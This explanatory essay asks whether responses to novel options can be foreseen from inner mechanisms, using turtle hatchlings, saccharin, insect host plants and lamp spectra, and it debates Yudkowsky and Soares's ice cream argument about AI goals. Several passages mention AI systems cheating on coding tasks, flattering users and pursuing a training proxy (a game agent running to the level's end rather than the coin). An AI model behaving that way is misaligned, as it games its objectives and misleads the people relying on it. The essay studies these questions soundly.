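# Predicting how animals and AI systems respond to new options from knowledge of their inner mechanisms

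## What does it mean to foresee a response to something new?

Animals and people regularly meet things that none of their ancestors met, such as electric lamps, plate glass and synthetic chemicals, and they often respond in ways that harm them or look odd. Biologists can usually offer an explanation of such a response once they have seen it. It is harder to say whether they could have predicted it from what they knew of the animal's senses and nervous system. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a version of this question.

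Sea turtles hatch mostly at night and find the water largely by crawling towards the brighter horizon, which on a natural beach is over the sea. Where people have put up lamps, hatchlings may crawl away from the sea instead. Exhaustion, dehydration and predators can then kill them, according to *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*.

*Aspartame—True or False?* recounts how, in 1879, the chemist Constantin Fahlberg forgot to wash his hands after a day in the laboratory and found that his bread at dinner tasted very sweet. The substance on his fingers was saccharin, which provides no energy and which no human ancestor had ever eaten, yet people have enjoyed it ever since.

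It seems that someone who knew that hatchlings head for the brighter horizon could have predicted that a lamp behind the beach would draw them inland. Fahlberg learned that saccharin was sweet by eating it, and he had no similar basis for predicting its taste because nobody in 1879 knew what on the tongue detects sweetness.

### Cues, mechanisms and novel options

A cue is a detectable feature, such as brightness or sweetness, that an animal uses as a sign of something that matters to it. A hatchling, for example, uses brightness as a sign of water. The mechanism is the set of parts inside an organism or a network, and the way they work, that turns an input into a response. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, write the human taste for sugar as an if–then rule: if a food tastes sweet, eat it at once. This rule helped ancestors who were short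 of food, because ripe fruit and other rich sources of calories tasted sweet. But an if–then rule only outlines a mechanism. This one doesn't specify which substances taste sweet, which a person would need to know to predict the response to saccharin.

A novel option is an object, substance, situation or choice that neither the individual nor its ancestors ever encountered (for an AI system, one that its training never included). Few novel options are entirely new. A male jewel beetle has no history with beer bottles, but their colour and gloss are not new to him. Yong and colleagues propose that males try to mate with bottles because bottles exaggerate the features of females. In *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps*, the ecologist Bruce Robertson separates cases like this, in which a new thing mimics an old cue, from cases in which an entirely novel signal triggers a response.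 Entirely novel signals expose what he calls hidden preferences, which the mechanism had all along but nothing in the animal's past had brought out.

A mismatch is a response that served an organism in its ancestral environment and misfires in a changed one. *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* offers a general schema. Take an organism with traits $P$, a measure of success $f$ (usually reproductive fitness), the environment $E_m$ in which the organism now lives and a reference environment $E_r$, such as the one its ancestors lived in. There is a mismatch when

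$$f(P, E_m) < f(P, E_r).$$

*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines mismatch without requiring harm, as any change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect for which selection favoured it. Cofnas points out that such a change can be beneficial. For example, a mouse's means of escaping cats do nothing where there are no cats, but the mouse is better off. The narrower definition, which requires harm, suits the harmful cases that fill the literature. Cofnas's objection is still useful to forecasters, who have to predict the response to a new option whether or not it turns out badly.

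Many responses to something new turn out well. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, a review of how animals cope with rapid human changes to their surroundings, reports that prey often flee at once from an exotic predator that resembles a familiar one. Responses that turn out badly are called evolutionary traps. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) described a trap as a break in the normal link between the cues an animal uses to make a decision and the outcomes of that decision. An animal in a trap may approach what harms it, avoid what would help it, or spend effort on something that does neither.

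Traps are possible because selection can act on a response only if some animal makes it. Suppose that ancestors met situation $x$ with frequency $p(x)$, that a mechanism $M$ produces the response $M(x)$, and that this response has the payoff $w(M(x), x)$. The average payoff of the mechanism is then

$$W(M) = \sum_x p(x)\, w(M(x), x).$$

For a novel option $p(x)$ is zero, so the response to it adds nothing to the sum. Two mechanisms that agree on everything the ancestors met therefore have the same $W$, even if they respond very differently to a street lamp. "Crawl to the sea" and "crawl to the brightest part of the horizon" produce the same path on a dark beach, so selection on dark beaches cannot favor one over the other. (The sum is a simplification because it treats the ancestral environment as one fixed list of situations, whereas a species may live in many environments while a trait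 evolves.) *Developmental plasticity*, a review of how early conditions shape later traits, similarly concludes that organisms can evolve flexible developmental responses only to environments that they meet repeatedly and consistently over evolutionary time.

Some animals seem to be good at dealing with novelty in general, and several researchers hold that general intelligence evolved for this purpose. Their critics call this a contradiction in terms, since adaptations evolve only to recurrent features of the environment. Cofnas thinks the idea is coherent because surroundings can keep changing, so that novelty recurs even though no particular change does. That seems right, and it makes room for learning. But to learn from a response, an animal has to see the result and get a second chance. A hatchling that dies on its first night gets neither. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary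 Traps* gives the example of a frog that lays eggs in a pond and leaves, and so does not see the pond dry out with her tadpoles in it. At the first encounter, at least, an animal has to rely on the mechanism it already has.

That mechanism's response to a novel option is not random, even though selection never acted on it, because the same parts produce it and they have definite properties outside the ancestral range as well as inside it. Knowing those properties can help a forecaster predict the response. A model that only fits the ancestral range is therefore not enough. In the 1990s some biologists used very simple neural networks to explain extravagant ornaments in animals, arguing that any recognition system will have hidden preferences for exaggerated signals. The paper *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* objected that the recognition systems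 of real animals may behave differently from such networks in important ways. If so, finding a preference in the network is not evidence that real animals share it.

### Forecasts, missed inferences and explanations after the fact

People use "predictable" loosely, often of things that nobody predicted. Dates help to sort the cases into three grades.

A forecast is a prediction that somebody stated before anyone had observed the response. A case belongs in this grade only if a dated document, such as a paper, a letter or a registered study plan, predates the first recorded observation. The prediction must also be specific enough for the animal's behaviour to prove it wrong, such as "hatchlings will crawl inland, towards the lamps" rather than "lighting may disturb wildlife". Dates matter because people often misremember what they predicted. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics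 and Related Fields* describes how researchers fit a hypothesis to a finding and then report it as if they had held it before looking at the data, sometimes without realising it. The remedy it discusses is a public, time-stamped registration of the study plan. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* adds that scientists find it harder to ignore failed predictions when they have written them down. Most of the classic animal cases are too old for registered plans, so the publication date has to be used instead.

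A response was foreseeable if it followed from published knowledge, whether or not anyone drew the inference in time. In principle, this depends on whether the last necessary premise was published before the response was first observed. But whoever assembles the premises already knows the response, and a large literature will usually contain some set of premises that leads to it. A fair test is whether the same literature would have supported a different response equally well. For instance, sea turtle hatchlings go towards light, but they also move away from tall dark shapes such as dunes and respond differently to different wavelengths, according to *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*. Someone who claims that their behaviour near a particular lamp was foreseeable has to show that the published facts, taken together, supported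 that behaviour over the alternatives.

The lowest grade is the after-the-fact explanation, which is found only after the response has been seen. At least one premise it needs was learned after the observation. Often that premise is the mechanism itself, which researchers looked for because the response puzzled them. Such an explanation can still be true, and it can supply the premises for predicting the response to the next new option.

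Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it matters when a prediction was made, if the mechanism is the same either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out the positions. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought that timing only seems to matter, because people who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some other ground for it, and that ground gives the hypothesis its extra weight.

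A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher suggests otherwise. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would rather bet on the second person's prediction for the hundredth toss, because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, even if nobody can say what the method is. One correct forecast about one animal is much weaker evidence, especially if nobody counted the forecasts that failed.

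If the question is whether a proposed mechanism is real, Keynes seems to have the stronger argument, and the date of an explanation matters mostly as a sign of whether someone built it to fit the response. Einstein's theory of relativity accounts for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about. By the usual account, he didn't use the oddity to construct the theory, so it still counts in the theory's favour. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel. An after-the-fact explanation that rests on independent physiology deserves similar credit. For practical decisions, however, timing is crucial. A council choosing lamps for a beach road needs the inference before the turtle eggs hatch, because even an excellent explanation a year later would be too late to protect that year's hatchlings.

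### What a prediction can rest on

The simplest way to predict how an animal will respond to something new is to expect it to do what it has done with similar things. This works well as long as the observer and the animal treat the same things as similar. Australian bush rats defend themselves more strongly against new predators that are closely related to predators they know, so their responses to new predators can be partly predicted from their responses to familiar ones. But past behaviour cannot show which of two features an animal is responding to if the two have always occurred together. If the bright horizon on unlit beaches has always been over the sea, observing turtle hatchlings there cannot show whether they are following the brightness or the sea.

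One can also predict a response from what selection favoured, by asking what the response is for and assuming that the animal will achieve it. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that one can often predict a system's behaviour from its goal and surroundings, with very few assumptions about its insides. Birds and aeroplanes, for example, both fly despite having little in common internally. The method can fail badly when the option is new. Selection favoured turtle hatchlings that reached the sea, so by this reasoning they should reach it even on a beach with lamps, but lamps can draw them inland. The method works better for general tendencies. For example, where familiar predators were very dangerous and fleeing needlessly did little harm, selection should have produced prey that also flee from many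 unfamiliar animals, whether or not these are a threat.

The remaining basis is the mechanism. The observer works out what the new thing does to the animal's sense organs and follows the effects inward from there. This method applies even if no ancestor ever met the thing, but the observer must know the mechanism in enough detail. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, judged that the sensory and cognitive mechanisms behind traps were still poorly understood, so for many known traps nobody has been able to try this method.

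In practice people mix the three. "Humans will like whatever tastes of calories" is partly a claim about what selection favoured and partly a guess about a mechanism. Much of the dispute over whether an observer could have predicted that humans would like ice cream is about how much the observer may assume about the mechanism.

Simon also saw that reasoning from goals has limits. In ordinary use, a bridge provides a level surface for vehicles, and drivers learn nothing about its materials. If it is overloaded, the way it fails reveals what it is made of. More generally, the behavior of a system that copes with its surroundings mostly reflects what those surroundings demand, and its inner make-up shows only when something overtaxes it. A novel option can also reveal an animal's inner make-up, but it need not overtax the animal. A street lamp does not strain a turtle hatchling's eye, and every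 part of the hatchling may be working normally, but brightness is no longer a reliable guide to the sea. The comparison also offers some hope for prediction, because engineers who know the strength of the steel and the design of the span can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail before it collapses.

Developers of AI systems are in much the same position as the driver on the bridge. They see a model's behaviour only on the options it has had in training and in tests, and then release it into a world that contains others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them very differently, one from robust features and the other from a brittle shortcut, and that without examining the internals nobody can tell which is which until the shortcut fails in use. Interpretability,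 research that tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network represent and do, is the counterpart of physiology. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also compare their work to biology, because evolution and the training of a network are both fairly simple procedures that produce intricate mechanisms, and they liken their tools to a microscope. Anthropic, the company that built the model they studied, says it looks inside because there are limits to what anyone can learn by talking to a model. Researchers can readily observe and alter a network's internal states, which is harder to do with a living brain. But the "features" they find inside networks are still a fuzzy notion, whereas a cell is well defined, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers usually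 check their accounts by altering a network's internals and seeing whether the output changes as expected. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes that they should also use what they find inside a model to predict its response to inputs it has never had, as someone forecasting the turtle's response to a lamp would have needed to do.

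## How much can be predicted without seeing the mechanism?

Working out how an animal's senses and brain produce a response can take decades. For predicting behaviour, that effort is worthwhile only if it gives better forecasts than easier methods do. Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism can still reason from what selection favoured, or extrapolate from records of the animal's past behaviour. According to a much-discussed argument about ice cream, an observer can predict very little by reasoning from selection.

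### The ice cream argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI, argue that nobody can predict what a powerful AI would want from knowing what its developers trained it to do. They rely heavily on an analogy with human evolution, in which two aliens watch apes on the savannah and try to work out what the apes' descendants will want. As *IABIED Book Review* retells the story, one alien expects humans to want only what selection favoured, and so to eat only nourishing food and have sex only when it leads to children. The other correctly expects various drives that merely accompanied reproduction in the past. Humans enjoy sucralose, an artificial sweetener without calories, and use contraception.

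Even an alien that expected such drives would have trouble predicting the details. Knowing that human ancestors needed fat, sugar and salt, it might predict that humans would enjoy raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not predict ice cream.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why selection produced tastes instead of a desire for nutrition. Human ancestors had to eat long before they could understand what food does for the body. Genes could fairly easily build taste buds and connect them to an existing reward system, but connecting rewards to the concept of nutrition would have required a brain that had the concept. So people ended up wanting sweetness, which used to indicate calories, which used to help them reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares call such desires "brittle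 proxies of proxies", and they think the desires diverge from the original target as technology supplies new options.

In another part of the supplement, they also report an informal poll about an option that was certainly novel. More than 1,500 people said whether they would pay one dollar for a million children around the world to be born with one of their chromosomes. Genetically, this is like having more than 20,000 children. An observer who assumed that humans want what natural selection favoured would have expected almost everyone to accept, but about 49% declined. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the imaginary offer came from "a shady superbeing".

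Sucralose is a better example for their purpose than ice cream. Ice cream is full of sugar and fat, so anyone who assumed that humans want calories would expect them to enjoy it. The same assumption would wrongly predict that humans wouldn't enjoy sucralose. An observer who realised that humans seek sweetness rather than calories could predict that they would enjoy a sweet substance with no calories, but not which substances would taste sweet.

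### Bear fat with honey and salt

Yudkowsky used ice cream as an example for years, and he used to say, wrongly, that nothing available to human ancestors combined as much sugar, salt and fat. Ice cream is roughly 20% sugar and 10% fat. Honey is about 82% sugar, so equal parts of honey and pure animal fat are 41% sugar and 50% fat, and ancestors could get both ingredients. When a critic pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky conceded the point and changed the example. He noted that people want their ice cream frozen, not melted, and that this preference matches nothing obvious in ancestral life. He thought the food that best satisfies human taste buds was "almost impossible to have called in advance by any simple means".

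The book then used honey and fat as the aliens' wrong guess. *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025), by the blogger Signore Galilei, tests the example's assumption that people would not much like the mixture. Galilei used rendered bear fat because raw fat might have carried parasites, and served it cold with honey and flaky salt, on bread and crackers, at a gathering of bloggers attended by about ten people. In a survey, six of them rated how much they enjoyed the snack and how much they enjoy ice cream, each out of 10. Everyone gave the snack at least 7. Two people rated it above ice cream, one gave both a 10, and three preferred ice cream. Both foods averaged 8.5.

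This is weak evidence about people in general. The tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat, and most of them probably knew the argument. They compared a new, carefully garnished food with their memory of ice cream, and a mouthful on a cracker doesn't show whether anyone would want a bowlful. The tasting does suggest that the aliens' guess was right within its limits, since at least some humans greatly enjoy bear fat served this way.

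Signore Galilei still thought the argument had some merit, because ice cream is what people mass-produce and send to grocery stores. Sceptics of the test similarly argued that if a third of people really preferred the snack to ice cream, somebody should be getting rich by selling it. Others replied that bears are very hard to farm, so the snack's absence from shops is weak evidence about its taste. The two sides were partly discussing different predictions.

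### Four things an observer might predict

The easiest thing to predict is the class of foods that people will like. Anyone who knew that human ancestors were often short of calories and salt could guess that their descendants would enjoy fatty, sweet and salty foods, including some that no ancestor had tasted. Ice cream and honeyed bear fat both belong to this class. Knowledge of selection doesn't settle borderline cases such as sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no calories, but most of what people enjoy falls clearly within the class.

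Naming a particular food in advance is much harder, because the class has countless members and nobody ever makes most of them. To come up with ice cream, an observer would have to think of milking domesticated animals, refining sugar from plants and freezing the mixture, which is largely invention. Predicting that people would enjoy ice cream if they were given some is a separate ability, and it is the only one of the two that a forecaster needs when the new option is already known.

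How people rank foods, meaning which one they would choose if they could have any of them, can't be predicted from a list of nutrients, because people don't always prefer more of a nutrient. In one experiment, people liked ice cream best at about 15% sugar and 15% fat, far less than a cook could put in. An observer who knew only that our ancestors needed sugar and fat could not predict where that peak lies, or that temperature affects it. The observer would have to measure people's preferences or learn a good deal about how taste works.

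Which foods are mass-produced depends on supply as well as taste. People have domesticated cattle but not bears, a cow can be milked for years while a bear yields its fat only once, and plant sugar is cheaper than honey. Someone who understood farming but knew very little about what humans enjoy could have predicted that dairy desserts would be more common than bear fat.

Yudkowsky and Soares need the ranking, especially the top of it, to be unpredictable. They worry about an AI powerful enough to get whatever it most prefers, and limits on supply would matter much less to such an AI than to a grocer. The appeal to mass production therefore doesn't help their argument. If people prefer honeyed bear fat and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, a richer humanity would switch to bear fat, and the aliens would have been right about what humans choose when they are free to choose.

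Predicting the class correctly is not enough to answer them either. They point out, for instance, that the data used to train chatbots do not clearly distinguish helping a person from getting the person to say it helped. An observer could correctly predict that a chatbot would pursue a goal of this kind and still be wrong about which of the two it would choose when they conflict.

To reach their conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show both that the ranking is unpredictable and that the favourite would probably be terrible for people. The second claim depends on how wide the range of possible favourites is. If an observer can predict the class the favourite belongs to, and everything in that class is tolerable, as with vanilla and strawberry, the exact ranking matters much less.

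### How critics have replied

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) questions the claim that an observer can learn nothing about what a mind will want from how it was selected or trained. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a claim that strong, and in their own story an alien correctly predicts that humans will pursue proxies. In their book, they deny a "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend and what an AI ends up wanting. But relying on this weaker claim weakens their case, because if developers can predict the broad features of an AI's preferences, they can try to produce ones they like, even if the details remain unknown.

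Hanson also objects that the argument proves too much. Human descendants will also change, through selection and culture, so by the same reasoning we should expect them to want alien things and kill anyone weaker. A defender of the book can answer that people who understand what they value can deliberately pass it on, whereas undirected change would probably lose it. The disagreement is then about how well AI developers understand what they are doing, which the ice cream example does little to settle.

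Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's review, went further and argued that the liking for ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception was predictable. He reasoned that an animal with limited brainpower needs detectors for useful achievements, such as finding food. Each detector can check only a few features, and with limited precision. Selection will have made it precise about the distinctions that mattered to the animal's ancestors and imprecise about the rest, so new things that share the checked features should set it off. Lieder thought that researchers could use the same reasoning to predict many failures of AI systems systematically. Erich Grunewald replied that this works for simple cases but not for poetry, chess or monasticism, and that researchers may be able to predict that failures are likely but not which ones will occur.

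Lieder's reasoning seems right but incomplete. A forecaster who follows it would look for things that share the few features a detector checks, but knowing about selection does not reveal what those features are. To find them, someone has to examine the detector or test many stimuli on it. Grunewald's examples are also hard to predict because they depend on culture as well as on individual brains. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Human Values Are Contingent*. To predict the values of modern humans, their aliens would have to foresee that humans would form societies and argue about morals, and how those arguments would unfold.

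Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute the analogy between evolution and AI training. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts all of a network's parameters to improve its performance. Barnett and colleagues think that this is more like a person's learning than like evolution, and that learning has fairly predictable results. For example, if someone grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, we can confidently predict that they will too.

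In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares had already drawn the opposite conclusion from this difference. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so selection had to find compact solutions. Our ancestors benefited from seeming to be good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simpler solution than genes that encoded a complete guide to faking it. Gradient descent can store vastly more patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour in many ways that involve no friendliness. They therefore see no reason to expect it to produce real friendliness, as selection did in humans.

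Barnett and colleagues are right that fine control over parameters lets a network fit its training examples closely, but a close fit doesn't settle what the network will do in situations the examples didn't cover. The *IABIED Book Review* gives an example that Yudkowsky and Soares could have used. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still went to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so training could not favour one over the other, as with the turtle hatchlings on dark beaches.

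AI developers have one advantage over natural selection. Like animal breeders, they can choose the environments in which they train, as *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out. The researchers could have moved the coin around during training, so that only an AI that went for the coin would have done well. This works for any option that somebody thinks of in time, but it helps less with options that nobody foresees or that developers cannot safely set up in training.

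Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain data after the fact and make no clear predictions about existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that misbehaviour by current models, such as cheating on coding tasks and excessive flattery, is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are distinctly human failings, and so fit human drives better. A prediction written down beforehand would have made it easier to tell who was right. The ice cream example has a similar weakness, since everyone who now asks whether an alien could have predicted ice cream already knows the outcome.

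### Predicting from records alone

A fairer test would build a method from one set of facts and score it on responses not used to build it. Ecologists have done this for caterpillars. Most caterpillars eat only certain plants, and plants brought to Europe from other continents give the native caterpillars new options. Pearse and Altermatt (2013), in *Predicting novel trophic interactions in a non-native world*, started from a table of which of 900 native European butterflies and moths feed on which of 1,944 native plants. They fitted a statistical model to these feeding links using information about the insects and plants and a family tree of the plants, without needing to examine how caterpillars taste leaves. They then used the model to predict which insects would feed on 459 introduced plants, and compared the predictions with hundreds of new feeding links that people had observed.

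Pearse and Altermatt describe the forecasts as accurate. They also found that the patterns governing how many native plants an insect uses were equally important in determining which foreign plants it takes up. *Neue Pflanzen* (2013), from Altermatt's institute, Eawag, gives examples of correct forecasts. The pale tussock moth now feeds on the North American red oak, and the small emperor moth can use a foreign cotoneaster. A geometer moth that eats native ragworts and mugworts has also begun to eat invasive goldenrods.

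These examples are successes picked for a press release, and "accurate" can be misleading here. The 900 insects and 459 introduced plants form 413,100 possible pairs, of which only hundreds were known feeding links. A model that predicted no link for every pair would be right more than 99% of the time without finding a single link. It is more informative to measure what share of the real links a model finds and what share of its predicted links are real. The second figure can understate the model's performance, because some predicted links may exist but not have been recorded.

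The links used in the test had formed over the previous hundred years, so the model's predictions were not strictly forecasts, and Altermatt said only that it *would have* predicted the moth on the red oak. But the model drew only on native plants, so the observed links on foreign plants were a fair test of it. The model can also make forecasts. Eawag suggested using it to predict whether the cinnabar moth will spread to foreign ragworts, and thought authorities could consult it before allowing a new plant into the country.

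So records can predict responses to some novel options quite well, which means knowledge of mechanism has to meet a higher standard than the one the ice cream argument sets. But Altermatt acknowledged that the method could not yet predict the short-term dynamics of insect communities. Knowing that an insect will feed on a plant also doesn't reveal which property of the plant attracts it, so a model of this kind could be wrong about a new plant that resembles the insect's usual hosts in most ways but lacks that property.

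The more serious limit is that the new thing must be related to, or resemble, things already on record. A red oak has relatives in Europe, so the model can use records of what eats them. Because a street lamp has no such relatives, anyone using records to predict an insect's response to it would first have to decide what it resembles, such as the moon, a fire or a patch of bright sky, and that depends on what the insect's eyes and brain pick out. Similarly, a complete list of the foods people had eaten before 1879 would not have helped anyone predict that the residue on Fahlberg's fingers would taste sweet.

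## How is a known mechanism turned into a forecast?

To predict an animal's behaviour from its inner mechanisms, biologists need a procedure for getting from a description of something new to the animal's response. For example, someone who knows which wavelengths a moth's eye absorbs still has to work out what the moth will do when a town changes its street lamps. Biologists can make such predictions by calculating how strongly a lamp stimulates the eye, treating the animal's choice as a decision under uncertainty with known gains and losses, or training an artificial neural network to stand in for the part of the brain that recognises a signal.

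### Adding up the light

The procedure for lamps, sensor weighting, starts from two curves. One gives the lamp's output $L(\lambda)$ at each wavelength $\lambda$. The other is the animal's spectral sensitivity $S(\lambda)$, which is how strongly its eye, or the whole animal, responds to light of each wavelength. The forecaster multiplies the two at every wavelength and adds up the products:

$$R = \sum_{\lambda} L(\lambda)\, S(\lambda)$$

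The total $R$ measures how strongly the lamp stimulates the animal. Lighting engineers calculate brightness for people the same way, but with the sensitivity of the human eye, and express it in lux. A lux meter therefore does not reliably measure how bright a lamp is for an insect.

Take an invented animal that is most sensitive to blue, and two invented lamps that each put out 10 units of light.

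| | Animal's sensitivity | Human sensitivity | Lamp A | Lamp B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (450 nm) | 1.0 | 0.04 | 4 | 1 |
| Green (550 nm) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Red (650 nm) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 9 |

Lamp B is safer for the animal than lamp A at equal output, but worse when both light the street equally brightly for people. At equal output, the animal's total is 4 + 2 + 0.2 = 6.2 for lamp A and 1 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.9 for lamp B. The same sum with human sensitivities gives 4.36 for lamp A and 0.94 for lamp B. Lamp B would therefore need about 4.6 times the output to light a street as brightly for people as lamp A does, which would raise its total for the animal to about 8.8.

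Longcore, Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Assessment of Lamp Spectrum to Quantify Ecological Effects of Light*, put this method into a public calculator that ranks lamps per lux or per unit of total power. They avoided field studies because LEDs have greatly widened the choice of spectra, and towns are replacing their old lamps too quickly for anyone to test every new type on every animal. For the sensitivity curve, they used action spectra, which record how strongly an organism responds to each wavelength. An action spectrum based on behaviour already includes what the brain does with the signal from the eye, but it holds only for the behaviour measured.

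Such measurements are scarce. According to the University of Southern California (USC), the calculator covers about two dozen kinds of lamp but only four groups of animals (insects, sea turtles, salmon and a seabird called Newell's shearwater), whose responses to light other researchers had already studied. It also offers a "wildlife average", which can hide conflicts between species. Idaho Dark Sky's *Adverse Effects of Lights on Wildlife* recounts that researchers at a 2002 conference on night lighting described cases in which yellow light was best for keeping insects away but disoriented some salamanders.

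The method assumes that the response depends only on $R$. A pure blue lamp with an output of 6.2 has the same total as lamp A, so the method gives both the same forecast. This is correct for an animal that relies on a single type of light receptor, because the receptor's signal depends on how much light it absorbs and doesn't separately encode the wavelength. An animal that compares the signals from several types of receptor can tell the two lamps apart and may treat them differently. Animals vary a good deal in this respect, so the biologist Seymoure (2019) expects them to perceive the colours of electric lamps differently. The sum also leaves out where the lamp stands, whether it flickers and what else is lit.

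Even when $R$ captures everything the animal responds to, it only ranks lamps. Doubling $R$ might double the number of moths at a lamp, or change nothing if the lamp already draws every moth within range. Forecasting from $R$ also requires knowing beforehand whether the animal moves towards light or away from it.

### Treating the response as a bet

To predict whether an animal will approach something, ecologists often borrow signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on unreliable evidence. Suppose that the things an animal's ancestors met were either good or bad, and that a proportion $p$ of them were good. Approaching a good one brought a benefit $B$, approaching a bad one had a cost $C$, and staying away brought nothing. The animal senses a cue $x$, such as a smell or a shape. On average, approaching pays if

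$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{good})}{P(x \mid \text{bad})} > \frac{C\,(1-p)}{B\,p}.$$

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often good things give off this cue than bad things do. The right-hand side is the threshold it has to exceed. The first assumption is that selection left animals with nervous systems that behave roughly as if they did this calculation, though no animal needs to do it. The second is that a living animal applies the old threshold to the new thing.

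Suppose an animal gains 1 unit by approaching a good thing and loses 5 by approaching a bad one. If 80% of the things its ancestors met were good, the threshold for approaching is 5 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 1.25, so slight evidence that a new object is good is enough. If only 20% were good, the threshold is 5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 20. Now suppose two animals, one from each past, meet a new object whose appearance is six times as common among good things as among bad ones. The animal whose ancestors met mostly good things approaches it because 6 is above its threshold of 1.25. The other stays away because 6 is below its threshold of 20, even though both animals have the same eyes.

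The threshold depends on the ancestral proportion of good things, not today's. If harmful lookalikes become common, the animal's threshold will be too low until learning or selection raises it. Islands without predators are an extreme case. If 99% of the large moving things that ancestors met were harmless, the threshold falls to about 0.05, and an animal will approach something that looks almost 20 times more like a danger than like anything safe. This fits the observation in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* that animals from such islands often ignore the signs of a predator.

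A model that only distinguishes approaching from staying away groups animals that flee with animals that take no notice. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* sorts encounters into a grid of nine types, by whether the thing is good, neutral or bad and whether the animal approaches, ignores or avoids it. The grid includes mistakes about harmless things, such as wasting energy to avoid passing tourists. Pollack and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, showed how to apply signal detection theory when an animal can approach, ignore or avoid something.

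Invented payoffs show how such a model works:

| | Thing is good | Thing is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 1 | −5 |
| Ignore | 0 | −1 |
| Avoid | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Avoiding always takes some effort. Ignoring takes none, but it is risky if the thing is bad, because a predator may attack an animal that stays put. Let $q$ be the probability that the thing is good, given the ancestral proportion and the cue. Approaching has the best average outcome when $q$ is above 0.8, avoiding when it is below 0.5, and ignoring in between.

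With three responses, an error can be large or small. A bad thing that closely resembles good ones, with $q$ above 0.8, draws the animal in and costs it 5. A bad thing that resembles them less, with $q$ at 0.6, say, leaves the animal where it is, at a cost of 1 when fleeing would have cost 0.5. Pollack and colleagues use the three responses to separate severe traps from moderate ones in this way, and to predict which animals are more likely to fall into a trap or to neglect something useful. (The word "severe" has another meaning in Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*. They call a trap severe if animals prefer the worse of two options, and an "equal-preference" trap if they merely fail to tell the options apart.)

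The model has some consequences that are hard to guess. Suppose the ancestral predators were more active hunters, so that the loss from ignoring a bad thing was 3 instead of 1. Ignoring is now never the best response, so the animal avoids everything with $q$ below 0.75 and approaches everything above it. It is slightly readier to approach than before because ignoring is no longer a safe alternative. Whenever it fails to avoid something bad, it now makes the severe error of approaching it.

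Putting numbers into the model is the hard part, because nobody measured the benefits, costs and proportions that an animal's ancestors faced, and different combinations give the same threshold. For example, a cost of 20 with half of all things good also gives a threshold of 20. Someone who has already seen the response can pick values that produce it, so a good fit is weak evidence that the behaviour was foreseeable. It is safer to predict a comparison. A forecaster can predict that prey from places with many kinds of predator will be quicker to flee a new one than prey from places with few, without putting a number on either group. The animal also has to detect the cue. In cloudy water, fathead minnows can't see new predators well enough to learn to respond to them.

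The sums above also assume that an animal's payoffs don't depend on what other animals do. When animals compete, they do depend on it, and *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) showed that even complete knowledge of the payoffs is then not enough to forecast behaviour. The paper used the hawk–dove game, a standard model of contests over a resource worth $V$. A "hawk" fights for the resource, and a "dove" gives way to hawks and shares with other doves. When two hawks meet, each gets $(V - C)/2$ on average, where $C$ is the cost of the fight. If $C$ is greater than $V$, selection leads to a population in which a proportion $V/C$ of choices are hawkish.

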